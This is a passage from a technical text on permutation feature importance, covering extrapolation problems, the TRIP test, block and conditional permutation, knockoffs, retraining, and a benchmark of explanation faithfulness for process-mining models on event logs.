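The forest averages these trees. If 70% of them are of the first kind, the output is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. With a threshold of 0.5 the label stays the same, so functional complexity doesn't capture the drop. If only 40% are of the first kind, the output is 0.42 and the label changes. Either way, the forest responds to an attribute unrelated to the outcome, mostly at points far from any training case.

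This explains why an irrelevant attribute looks important, but it doesn't fully explain why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both gained importance in the main simulation, where both matter equally. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated attributes together produce a stronger signal than two independent ones, so the trees split on them more often and follow their effect more closely at the edges of the data.

Neural networks fail in another way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data and found that their outputs differed more the further the inputs were from the training cases. They compare this to high-degree polynomials, which can fit a set of points closely but vary wildly beyond them. Two equally accurate networks can therefore get different scores just because their outputs happen to differ far from the training cases.

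A model with a simple formula can also make extreme predictions on unrealistic inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston Housing data. The most accurate was a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of attributes. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the model's squared error by about 220, more than two and a half times the total variance of the house prices. When they restricted the replacements to realistic values, the rise was only 0.72. Marginal Shapley values, which also combine values from different cases, had the same problem with this model. One house had a market value of 8.8 thousand dollars and a predicted value of 6.0, but its property tax rate got a Shapley value of 448. Some of the artificial rows used to calculate it had predicted prices of around minus one million dollars.

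On these data, the random forest was the least affected of the three models. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range, whereas a product of two attributes can grow without limit for an unusual pair of values. The kind of model that was safest in the 2019 simulation therefore became the most erratic once it included some products of attributes. Good accuracy on test data didn't reveal this problem, because test data contain only real combinations.

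Functional complexity limits the effect of extreme outputs, since a label can change only once however far the output moves. But it doesn't protect against many moderately wrong outputs, which is one way dependence between groups can push a score above 50%.

### The TRIP test

Foote and Krizanc (2025) developed TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation) to check whether extrapolation has inflated a random forest's permutation scores. The test measures how far a shuffled row lies from the training cases that determine its prediction.

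For each tree $i$, let $L_i(x)$ be the set of training cases in the leaf that row $x$ reaches. The test takes the average distance $d$ between the row and all these cases, over all $t$ trees:

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{z \in L_i(x)} d(x,z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}|L_i(x)|}$$

This distance is never zero in practice, even for ordinary rows, so the test needs a standard of comparison. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers between 0 and 1, which is independent of everything else. Shuffling this column yields rows as realistic as the originals. The null hypothesis is that shuffling attribute $j$ leaves rows no farther, on average, from the training cases behind their predictions than shuffling the random column does. The test statistic is the average difference over $m$ cases:

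$$s_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(D_k^{(j)} - D_k^{(B)}\right)$$

Here $D_k^{(j)}$ is the distance for case $k$ after shuffling attribute $j$, and $D_k^{(B)}$ is the distance after shuffling the random column. If the null hypothesis is true, the two distances in each pair are interchangeable. The test therefore swaps them at random within each pair, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of recomputed statistics that are more extreme than the original one, and a small value is evidence of extrapolation.

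Foote and Krizanc first simulated an outcome that was the sum of eight attributes, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for these two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each of the independent attributes was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which a correlation coefficient would have missed.

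In a third simulation, six of the eight attributes formed two blocks of three, with a correlation of 0.75 inside each block. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent attributes last, while conditional permutation, which shuffles only among similar cases, ranked them first. The test clearly flagged the six correlated attributes. When one block had a correlation of only 0.25, the p-values for that block were inconclusive, mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, and the importance of its attributes was only slightly inflated.

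Foote and Krizanc call a score inflated by comparing it with the conditional permutation score, which they treat as the true importance. However, Zhu and Apley (2025) argue in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that conditional permutation substantially understates the importance of strongly correlated attributes, and that this is just as concerning as extrapolation. Some of the gap between the two scores could therefore exist because the conditional score is too low. The p-values don't have this problem, because they depend only on distances.

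The test has several limits for someone who wants to check a process model:

- It relies on the leaves of trees, so it doesn't apply to neural networks or logistic regressions.
- It requires training a forest with an extra column, so it examines a slightly different model from the one in use.
- It detects extrapolation, but doesn't measure how much of a score comes from it.
- It loses power when there are many attributes.

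The last of these is serious for event logs. In simulations with up to 250 attributes and at most 150 cases, the p-values for correlated attributes rose with the number of attributes, with every distance measure Foote and Krizanc tried. In that many dimensions, all distances become similar. Their solution is to combine the attributes into a few components before training. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components, but only 34 cases were left for testing and the p-values were only suggestive. Replacing the hundreds of control-flow columns in a building-permit log with components would require training a new model and leave the original untested.

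Foote and Krizanc leave the choice of distance measure to future work. With Euclidean distance, an amount in euros would outweigh every count column unless the analyst rescales it.

### When copies hide reliance

*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example by the makers of the software library scikit-learn, shows a case in which scores come out too low. A random forest is trained to recognise breast cancer from a set of measurements, many of them closely related, and gets 97% of new cases right. Yet shuffling any single measurement lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points. The example explains that when one measurement is shuffled, the forest gets the same information from a related one. The low scores therefore don't mean that none of the measurements matters, since a model that used none of them could not be right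 97% of the time.

Whole attribute groups can substitute for each other in the same way. Suppose documents are missing from half of the bank's applications, and all three attribute groups record this. Control flow has a column for a call about documents, the event attributes have a column for the status "incomplete", and the case attributes have a flag. Each column is 1 if documents are missing and 0 otherwise. The model denies an application if at least two of the columns are 1.

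If the bank shuffles one group, the other two still agree and outvote it, so no label changes. If it shuffles two groups independently, the label changes only when both receive the wrong value. Each does so with probability one half, so this happens in a quarter of the cases. If it moves all three together as one block, each application gets the documents status of a random application, and the label changes half of the time. The table also gives the result when a share $p$ of the applications have missing documents:

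| What the bank replaces | Labels changed if $p = 0.5$ | Labels changed in general |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 0% | 0 |
| Two groups, shuffled independently | 25% | $p(1-p)$ |
| Two groups, moved together | 50% | $2p(1-p)$ |
| All three groups, moved together | 50% | $2p(1-p)$ |

The three separate scores are all zero, even though the model uses only these groups. More cases or more shuffles wouldn't help, because when one group is shuffled, the other two always agree. The upper limit of $3/n$ for a score of zero is correct here, but it applies only to the rate at which labels change when one group is shuffled alone, not when two are shuffled together.

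These zeros could lead an analyst to reject a correct explanation. For an application with missing documents, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the explanation must account for a difference of 0.5. In the marginal version of Shapley values, revealing the first group changes nothing, because the two hidden groups still agree and decide the vote. Revealing the second settles the vote and adds the whole 0.5, and revealing the third adds nothing. Each group comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a value of 1/6. These equal values are correct because the groups are equally important, but the analyst would see a non-zero value next to a score of zero for each group.

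A different model trained on the same data could avoid this problem. If the only case attribute it used were the flag, the score would be 50% for the case attributes and 0% for the other two groups. The kind of model depends on the training method. A random forest considers only a random selection of attributes at each split, so it tends to spread its reliance over copies. A Lasso tends to keep one copy and drop the rest. Comparing the separate scores of a forest and a Lasso could then suggest that control flow matters in only one of them, when both learned the same thing about missing documents.

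Exact copies are rare, but partial ones are common in event logs. In the Dutch loan log, three employees handled 86% of the steps that assess potential fraud, so their names in the event attributes indicate that a fraud check probably took place. Without the control-flow column for that check, a model could still recover much of the information from the officer columns. The bank can look for this by replacing pairs of groups as well as single ones. Testing every combination takes only seven tests with three groups, but 1,023 with ten.

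### Are odd inputs legitimate probes?

Defenders of permutation reply to the criticism about impossible rows that a model is a function, with an output for every input it accepts. Someone who wants to know what the function computes may try any of these inputs, just as an engineer may test a bridge with a load that no traffic would produce. Janzing and colleagues made this argument for marginal Shapley values.

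The reply changes how one should read the 2019 simulation. Hooker and Mentch compared each score with the coefficients that generated the data, and by that standard the forests' scores were wrong. But a forest trained on an outcome equal to $x_1$ does respond to $x_2$ when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. A score that detects this response describes the forest correctly, even though the outcome doesn't depend on $x_2$.

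Odd inputs can also become normal, as they would if the bank's phone system broke down. Zhu and Apley make the same point about two attributes whose effects nearly cancel out in the existing data but become large once somebody controls the attributes separately. A bank would create such a situation by reassigning its officers or changing its screening procedure, and it would be better to learn beforehand how the model will react.

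The reply doesn't work for someone who asks what drives the model's predictions in practice. The model that accepts a file only if it has both an approved result and an approval step is sensitive to contradictions between them, but if no file contains a contradiction, this sensitivity has never affected an applicant. Molnar and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider extrapolation a problem when studying a model's behaviour under realistic data, but say it can be the correct choice when studying its sensitivity outside such data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise recommends marginal attributions for debugging a model and conditional ones for measuring predictive importance under the observed data.

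An explanation of a prediction is usually the first kind of claim, about what the function computes. Stevens and De Smedt note that an explanation can match the model's predictions without being faithful. Two of the four screening models can match on every real file and still differ on contradictory ones, so only contradictory files can show which model an explanation describes. Chen and colleagues also conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations, because the goal is normally to explain the model itself.

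However, people often read explanations as claims about practice. A manager who sees a score of 50% for control flow will probably conclude that the steps taken decide half of the applications. The reply doesn't support that reading. It justifies using an impossible row to test whether the function responds to an attribute, but a percentage also depends on how often each row appears in the test. Real applications determine how often realistic rows should count, but they can't determine this for a rejected file with an approval step. That row makes up a quarter of the test only because shuffling produces it that often.

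The bank can at least measure how much of a score comes from rows that break a known rule, by checking each altered row for a minimum above a maximum, a loan with two purposes, or activity and officer counts with different totals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels change, 180 of them in the 600 rows that break a rule. The overall score is 20%, but the score for the other 400 rows is 5%. Those 400 may still include combinations that break no known rule but never occur, such as a fraud check by an officer who has never done one.

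## Conditional permutation, block permutation and retraining

Plain shuffling can create impossible applications, and it can miss a group when other columns repeat its information. The bank can reduce both problems by enlarging its groups and moving each one as a block. It can also swap values only between similar applications, or train a new model without the group. These tests can give different results because they measure different things.

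### Moving a group as one block

In a block permutation, each application takes all the group's values from one other application. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2014) does this by applying the same random permutation to every attribute in the group. This preserves the relations within the group, so an altered row still has exactly one loan purpose, and its smallest offer doesn't exceed its largest. It breaks only the group's links with the outcome and the remaining attributes.

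They used the method to find which flight parameters predict a long landing. Each parameter, such as altitude, is a curve over time, which they converted into numbers called wavelet coefficients. One parameter therefore took up many columns, as the officer does in an encoded event log. Permuting those columns together gave the parameter a single score. They also merged pairs of correlated parameters into single groups.

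Suppose the outcome is the sum of a function $f_G$ of the group and a function of the other attributes, plus noise, and the model has learned both functions. Gregorutti and colleagues prove that the rise in squared error is then

$$PI_G = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_G(x_G))$$

If $f_G = x_1 + x_2$, where each attribute has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, permuting either attribute alone gives an importance of 2. Permuting them together gives $2(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 7.6$, which is more than the sum of their separate importances, 4. For $x_1 - x_2$, the separate importances are still 2, but the joint importance is only $2(1 + 1 - 1.8) = 0.4$, because the difference between the two attributes hardly varies in real data.

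A block score also reflects how the model was trained. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) simulated three groups of ten attributes that entered the outcome through the same formula. The groups got equal scores when the correlations within them were equally strong. When those correlations differed, the least correlated group scored, on average, less than half as high as the most correlated one. The gap was larger for a random forest than for another kind of model, and the forest's trees mostly made their first split on attributes from the highly correlated group, including irrelevant ones. Part of the gap may be real, because a group's importance depends on its internal correlations, as the formula above shows.

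To account for group size, Gregorutti and colleagues divide a group's importance by its number of attributes, so the smaller of two equally important groups ranks higher. Au and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. One group has six attributes, two of which matter, and another has two, one of which matters. The first group is about twice as important but ranks below the second after the division. Dividing a functional complexity score by the 266 control-flow columns of a building-permit log would similarly hide how many labels can change when the group is permuted.

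Block permutation takes no more computation than plain shuffling, but it preserves only the relations inside the group. The bank can preserve more relations by merging groups. If it permutes control flow and event attributes together, the activity counts and officer counts still add up to the same number of steps. In the screening example, permuting the result and the approval step together produces only files that could exist, and all four models score 50%. However, the bank no longer learns which of the two columns each model uses.

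### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation keeps the original groups but restricts which values can be exchanged. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) introduced it for forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, using the example of hospitals where more surgical complications are associated with more deaths. The correlation disappears among patients who are equally ill, so the complication rate adds little information about mortality once the severity of the illness is known.

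They treat each kind of shuffling as a test of a hypothesis. Write $y$ for the outcome, $Z$ for the other attributes and $\perp$ for "is independent of":

$$\text{plain: } x_j \perp (y, Z) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } x_j \perp y \mid Z$$

Plain shuffling leaves the distribution of the data unchanged only if $x_j$ is independent of both the outcome and the other attributes $Z$. A high score can therefore come partly from the link between $x_j$ and $Z$, which is not evidence that $x_j$ helps to predict the outcome. Conditional permutation preserves that link.

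For each tree in the forest, the procedure is:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on cases outside its training sample.
2. Collect the cutpoints at which the tree splits the attributes in $Z$, and extend each one across the whole data set to form a grid.
3. Shuffle $x_j$ within each cell of the grid.
4. Measure the accuracy again and record the drop.

The score is the average drop over all trees. If a tree splits the number of calls between 1 and 2 and the amount at €20,000, the grid has four cells. A large loan with three calls can then get its officer only from another large loan with at least two calls.

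Strobl and colleagues tested conditional permutation on simulated data with twelve attributes, four of which were correlated at 0.9 with each other. Plain permutation greatly overrated these four. With conditional permutation, the two most influential of them scored about the same as two independent attributes with coefficients of the same size. It still overrated the two weaker ones, but less than plain permutation did.

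Equal scores may look like the right answer, but complete conditioning would not produce them. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch prove that the conditional importance is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid \text{the other attributes})$$

This is the formula for plain permutation with the variance of $x_j$ replaced by the variance that remains once the other attributes are known. In the 2008 simulation, about 13% of the variance remains for each of the four correlated attributes, so their scores should have been far lower than those of equally influential independent attributes. They were not that low, evidently because the grid preserved only part of the correlation.

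Later work fits this interpretation. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* used larger trees, which divide the data more finely. In most settings, the independent attributes scored higher than equally influential correlated ones, and their scores varied a lot. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, accordingly treat the strictness of the conditioning as a setting that moves the score closer to the conditional or the plain version.

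The 2008 method works only for forests. *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to any model by training a separate decision tree to predict $x_j$ from the other attributes. Each leaf of this tree defines a subgroup, and the analyst shuffles $x_j$ only within subgroups. If Visser handles only car loans, a tree that predicts the officer will probably split on the loan's purpose, and shuffling will then leave Visser's name among the car loans.

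The subgroups are easy to interpret, and each can have its own score. In data on bicycle rentals, for example, temperature helped to predict demand in winter but not in summer. Standard regression trees separate subgroups only by differences in the average of $x_j$, so they can miss a subgroup with the same average but a wider spread. Molnar and colleagues therefore also tried transformation trees, which compare whole distributions. Even a suitable tree leaves some correlation inside each subgroup when two attributes vary together continuously, so some altered rows remain unrealistic.

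### Predicting the attribute and shuffling the rest

Another way to condition is to split an attribute into a part that the other attributes predict and a remainder. Fisher and colleagues had suggested this, and Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, turned it into a statistical test:

1. Train a random forest to predict the attribute from the others.
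2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the altered rows and record the rise in error.
5. Repeat with new shuffles, divide the average rise by its standard deviation, and convert the result into a p-value.

Suppose the forest predicts 3 calls for an application that has 4, and 0.5 calls for one that has none. The residuals are 1 and −0.5. If the two applications swap residuals, the first gets 2.5 calls and the second 1.5. The first still has more calls than the second, as the other attributes suggest, but neither value is possible because the number of calls must be whole. Chamma and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids fractions by drawing actual values from the leaves of the forest.

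They tested the residual version with a neural network on simulated data with 300 cases and 100 attributes, five of which influenced the outcome. The attributes formed ten blocks, with correlations between 0 and 0.8 inside each block. The test was meant to flag at most 5% of the irrelevant attributes, and it stayed within that limit at every level of correlation. Plain permutation exceeded the limit when the correlation was high, although it ranked the attributes almost as well. In a wider comparison at a correlation of 0.8, retraining and a method based on artificial copies of attributes also controlled the error rate reliably, but the 2008 forest method did so less reliably.

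The evidence from real data is weaker. Chamma and colleagues predicted the age of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Plain permutation flagged 66 brain measurements as important, but the conditional test did not flag 16 of these. Chamma and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations between the measurements, but nobody knows which of the 66 are truly relevant. When they simulated outcomes from the volunteers' real attributes, both methods kept to the 5% false-positive rate because most of the correlations were weak. So it is uncertain how many of the 16 plain permutation flagged by mistake.

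### Two meanings of "false positive"

The 5% rate applies to attributes that add nothing about the outcome once the others are known. A fitted model may use such an attribute anyway. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, but training on a small sample has produced the model $f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$. If both attributes are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, shuffling $x_2$ has these effects:

| Measure | Plain shuffle of $x_2$ | Conditional shuffle of $x_2$ |
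|---|---|---|
| Average squared change in output | 0.02 | 0.0038 |
| Rise in squared error | 0.018 | 0 |

The 0.018 is a false positive for a scientist studying the outcome, because $x_2$ is irrelevant once $x_1$ is known. An auditor studying the model would consider it correct and the conditional score of 0 a false negative, because $x_2$ is in the model's formula.

Chamma and colleagues use a linear model to explain the errors of plain permutation. They prove that an irrelevant but correlated attribute can keep a non-zero score however large the test set is. The score tends to a limit proportional to the model's coefficient for the attribute, so an attribute with a coefficient of zero still scores zero.

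More generally, if a model is deterministic, no kind of shuffling can make it appear to use an attribute it doesn't use. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020), which lets the analyst choose which attributes to condition on, notes that its measure gives zero to attributes the model doesn't use. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls a high score for an attribute with no effect of its own "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance.

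A claim that conditional permutation removes false positives is therefore no reason for the bank to prefer it when checking whether its model uses the officer. Its advantage is that it produces more realistic rows. In the example, the conditional shuffle still changes the output, so the bank would detect that the model uses $x_2$ by measuring outputs instead of errors.

### Restricted permutations and knockoffs

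Adding shuffled residuals can push a value out of range. An application with a prediction of 0.2 calls and a shuffled residual of −0.5 would get −0.3 calls. To address this, Borgonovo and colleagues (2026) first replace each value with its normal score, the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution. They then predict one attribute's scores from the other attributes' scores, shuffle the residuals, add them back, and convert the new scores to the original units.

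Suppose a loan amount has a normal score of 1.5, and the score predicted from the other attributes is 1.2, so the residual is 0.3. If the shuffle replaces the residual with −0.5, the new score is 0.7. That corresponds to the 76th percentile, so the application gets the amount at that percentile of the bank's loans. Amounts assigned this way always fall within the range of the real ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the attributes have a Gaussian copula. Attributes have a Gaussian copula if, after each one is converted to normal scores, the scores together follow a multivariate normal distribution.

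They also tried the same conversion with knockoffs, artificial copies of attributes generated without looking at the outcome. The copies relate to the other attributes as the originals do, but carry no extra information about the outcome. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select relevant attributes while limiting the share of false discoveries. Here, the analyst replaces an attribute with its copy and measures how much the model's error rises.

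Borgonovo and colleagues tested both methods on the simulation that Hooker and Mentch used in 2019. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated, the estimates matched the true importance for linear models, neural networks and random forests. When their correlation was 0.9, the true importance of each fell from 0.167 to 0.033. Both methods came close to that value for the linear models and neural networks, but the results for the random forests varied more.

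Borgonovo and colleagues define the "true value" in this experiment as what $x_1$ contributes beyond the other attributes, which is little when $x_2$ is nearly the same. In 2019, Hooker and Mentch expected $x_1$ to rank level with $x_3$ because the two have the same coefficient. A score of 0.167 for a linear model is therefore five times too high by the first standard but correct by the second. Another score that Borgonovo and colleagues tested, based on small changes to an attribute's actual value, rated $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$ despite the correlation, so it failed the first standard but would have met the second.

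On the Boston Housing data, the two restricted methods gave different results. For the linear regression, the knockoff method reduced the zoning attribute's importance from about 220 to 54, while the residual method reduced it to 0.72. In theory, the two methods give the same result for a perfect model if the attributes have a Gaussian copula. A gap this large suggests that the assumption fails here, or that at least one method estimated the dependence badly. The results were closer for the neural network, where plain shuffling gave the attribute for highway access an importance about four times as high as the residual method did, and about three times as high as the knockoff method did.

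The assumption also excludes some simple relations. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sine and cosine of a random angle, $x_1$ doesn't help predict the average of $x_2$. The residual is then the whole value, so shuffling residuals is the same as plain shuffling. Event logs are also difficult because a column of only zeros and ones can't be converted into a normal distribution. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) instead draws new values from a generative model that learns the distribution from data. A setting controls how strictly the model conditions on the other attributes.

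### The exact copy

Conditional permutation cannot detect that a model uses an attribute if another attribute is an exact copy of it. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. Cases with the same $x_2$ also have the same $x_1$, so shuffling $x_1$ among them only swaps identical values and leaves the error unchanged. Both attributes therefore score zero, even though the model uses $x_1$.

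Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that two highly correlated attributes can both have a conditional importance of zero, and say this results from how conditional importance is defined, not from their procedure. With standard normal attributes, the importance of $x_1$ under this model is $2(1 - r^2)$, as calculated earlier, which falls to 0.04 at $r = 0.99$.

More data or a better conditioning method can't solve this, because the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ differ only on rows that never occur. The analyst must therefore choose between using only realistic rows and finding out which of the two columns the model uses.

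The bank faces this choice if each of its officers handles a different type of loan. Shuffling officers among loans of the same type then leaves every loan with its original officer, so the score is 0%, whereas plain shuffling gave about 90% in the earlier example. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often another officer would change a real decision, because the log contains no type of loan handled by more than one officer.

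When dependence is only partial, the bank can combine the two kinds of permutation by moving all the officer columns as a block, but only between applications with the same purpose and number of steps. The officer counts then match the activity counts, and Visser never appears on a home improvement loan. For a recurrent neural network, the bank can similarly replace a case's whole sequence of officers with the sequence from another case of the same length.

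Shuffling within cells gives some applications few others to exchange values with. If 1,000 applications fall into 200 cells of five, a random shuffle leaves each application with its own values 20% of the time. An application that is alone in its cell always keeps its own values. Unchanged applications lower the score even if the model depends heavily on the officer, so the bank should also report how many applications received different values.

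### Retraining without the attribute

Retraining avoids artificial rows. The analyst deletes the attribute or group, trains a new model on the remaining attributes, and compares the two models' errors on new data. A variant shuffles the attribute before training instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of columns the same.

Au and colleagues compared retraining with block permutation on three groups of ten attributes. The first two groups were nearly copies of each other, and the third was almost independent of them. The outcome depended twice as strongly on the signal shared by the first two groups as on the third group's signal.

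| Group | Rise in error after block permutation | Rise in error after retraining without the group | Fall in error from training on the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Near-copy of the first | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third group | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The original model relied on both of the first two groups, since permuting either one raised its error. Deleting either one and retraining did not raise the error, because the new model got the same information from the other group. Training on each group alone shows that both are informative. An analyst who saw only the middle column might delete both groups and lose the most useful information in the data.

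Retraining therefore tests whether the attribute is necessary for accurate prediction, not whether the original model uses it. Suppose the bank deletes the officer columns and retrains, and the new model is just as accurate. The original model may still have denied applications because of the officer, and the new model's accuracy does not justify those decisions. Molnar and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction, writing that retraining "answers a fundamentally different question".

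Conditional permutation behaves more like retraining than like plain shuffling when attributes are correlated. Hooker and Mentch computed conditional importance and three kinds of retraining importance in a simulation. All four measures ranked the attributes in the same order, and all four gave lower importance to $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the two became correlated. For linear models with linear dependence between attributes, they also proved that deleting an attribute and retraining raises the error by about half the attribute's conditional importance. For example, at a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ has a conditional importance of 0.38 in the model $f = x_1$, and retraining without it raises the error by about 0.19.

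Plain permutation and retraining can also lead to different choices of attributes. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 attributes, temperature ranked as important under plain permutation but quite low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst who selected attributes by plain permutation might have kept temperature instead of the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

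Retraining takes more computing time than shuffling, although testing three attribute groups takes only three new models. Testing columns one at a time takes a new model for each column. Chance differences between training runs also matter more if the bank counts changed labels, because two equally accurate models can disagree on individual applications. The bank would then have to compare its count with the number of labels that differ between models trained on the same columns.

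| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the model use this group on any possible input? | Move the group as a block without restrictions and look for any change in output |
| Does the model use it on realistic inputs? | Move the block only between similar cases and look for any change in output |
| Do the predictions depend on information that several groups share? | Move all of those groups together |
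| Does an attribute add information about the outcome beyond the others? | Permute it conditionally and measure the rise in an accurate model's error |
| Can the bank stop recording the attribute without losing accuracy? | Retrain without it |

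## What the test found on models of business processes

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Process Mining* (2022, revised 2023), Stevens and De Smedt computed functional complexity for seven kinds of model trained on real event logs. On one building-permit log, replacing the control-flow attributes changed more than 90% of the labels for every model except the two neural networks. For the networks, replacing any of the three attribute groups changed almost no labels, even though their explanations gave weight to every control-flow and event attribute. Stevens and De Smedt therefore doubted those explanations, although both results are harder to interpret than they seem.

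### Thirteen tasks and seven models

The thirteen prediction tasks come from the larger benchmark by Teinemaa and colleagues and do not include the Dutch loan log. Four use records from the gynaecology department of a Dutch hospital to predict whether a patient's treatment will break a rule, such as one requiring at least one of two tumour marker tests. Five use building-permit applications from five Dutch municipalities. Three concern patients with symptoms of sepsis, and the model predicts a return to the emergency room within 28 days, admission to intensive care, or an unusual type of discharge. In the last task, the model predicts whether a manufacturer will reject any work orders for an item.

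| Model | How it predicts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (LR) | Weighted sum of the attributes | Its coefficients |
| Logit leaf model (LLM) | A decision tree splits the cases, and each leaf has its own logistic regression | Its coefficients |
| Generalised logistic rule model (GLRM) | Weighted sum of yes/no rules about the attributes | Its rules and their weights |
| Random forest (RF) | Many trees vote | Shapley values |
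| XGBoost (XGB) | Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones | Shapley values |
| LSTM | A recurrent neural network reads the events in order | Attention weights |
| CNN | A neural network applies filters to the sequence of events | Attention weights |

Stevens and De Smedt trained the models on earlier cases and tested them on later ones, as Teinemaa and colleagues had done. If a training case was still running when the test period began, they removed its events from that period so the models couldn't learn from them. They also shortened long cases, keeping only the first 40 events for the building permits.

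They dropped a task altogether if the models' average AUC was below 50, which on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100 is worse than random ranking. If the average was below 75, they left the task out of the analysis of explanations. By the published AUCs, one sepsis task falls below the first cut-off, with an average of 46, and another sepsis task and the manufacturing task fall below the second, with 68 and 65. The excluded sepsis tasks are numbered differently in the text and the table of AUCs, and some of the comparisons of explanations still include all thirteen tasks. The second cut-off isn't necessary for functional complexity, because a model that ranks cases badly still computes its outputs from its inputs.

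### Comparing explanations with permutation importance

The benchmark also has two scores for faithfulness. Importance rank correlation (IRC), which the 2022 version called monotonicity, compares the explanation's ranking of the attributes with a ranking by permutation importance. It is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $p$ attributes without ties, where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of attribute $j$,

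$$IRC = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Suppose an explanation ranks the calls first, then the amount, the officer and the purpose, and permutation importance gives the same order with the first two swapped. Two ranks each differ by 1, so the IRC is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

The level of disagreement (LOD@10) ignores the order. It takes the ten most important attributes in each ranking, counts how many belong to each attribute group, and computes the distance between the counts:

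$$LOD@10 = \sqrt{\sum_{t}(a_t - e_t)^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the number of attributes from group $t$ in the top ten by permutation importance, and $e_t$ is the number in the explanation's top ten. If the first list has eight control-flow attributes, one case attribute and one event attribute, and the second has six, one and three, the distance is $\sqrt{4 + 0 + 4} = 2.83$. Two completely different lists can have a distance of 0 if they have the same number of attributes from each group.

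Both scores use permutation importance as the standard, so they can only be as good as that measure. The algorithm printed in the 2022 version calculates it by replacing the values of one attribute, under the same rule as in functional complexity, and taking the root mean square change in the model's predictions on the training data.

The results for logistic regression show that this standard is unreliable. In the 2023 results, the logistic regressions had the lowest average IRC of all the models except the CNNs. But a logistic regression's explanation consists of the coefficients it computes with, so it can't be unfaithful. The 2022 version had set the score of such models to 1 by definition. A low IRC can come from the units of the coefficients, or from a replacement rule that makes rare values common, so it is weak evidence against attention weights too. Stevens and De Smedt also conclude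 that more accurate models tend to have less faithful explanations, and the logistic regressions are one of their main examples.

### The building-permit log

The 2023 version analyses the log of the first municipality, BPIC2015(1), in detail. An application is "regular" if staff always retrieve missing data at some point after sending a confirmation receipt, and "deviant" otherwise, so the label depends entirely on control flow. The log has 696 applications with a median of 42 events, and the rarer outcome makes up 23% of the applications.

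For each group of attributes, the table gives the number with non-zero weight and the functional complexity score. The five non-neural models had 266 control-flow, 35 case and 88 event attributes available. The neural networks had 1, 17 and 11.

| Model | AUC | Control-flow attributes | Case attributes | Event attributes | Control-flow score | Case score | Event score | IRC | LOD@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
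| XGB | 87.96 | 50 | 21 | 64 | 91.78 | 5.70 | 18.27 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| GLRM | 89.21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 94.81 | 26.68 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| LSTM | 90.29 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| CNN | 90.66 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 3.61 |
| RF | 92.16 | 222 | 34 | 86 | 90.32 | 2.13 | 6.34 | 0.34 | 4.24 |
| LR | 93.42 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 95.84 | 1.46 | 0 | 0.47 | 2.83 |
| LLM | 93.67 | 149.5 | 24.5 | 49.5 | 98.75 | 4.37 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 3.74 |

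The half attributes of the logit leaf model are presumably averages over two leaves.

Parsimony, the number of attributes in an explanation, is a poor predictor of the scores. The rule model's 4 control-flow attributes produced a higher score than the forest's 222. The contrast is sharper for the 35 case attributes. The forest gave weight to 34 of them and the rule model used only two, yet replacing the case attributes changed 2% of the forest's labels and 27% of the rule model's.

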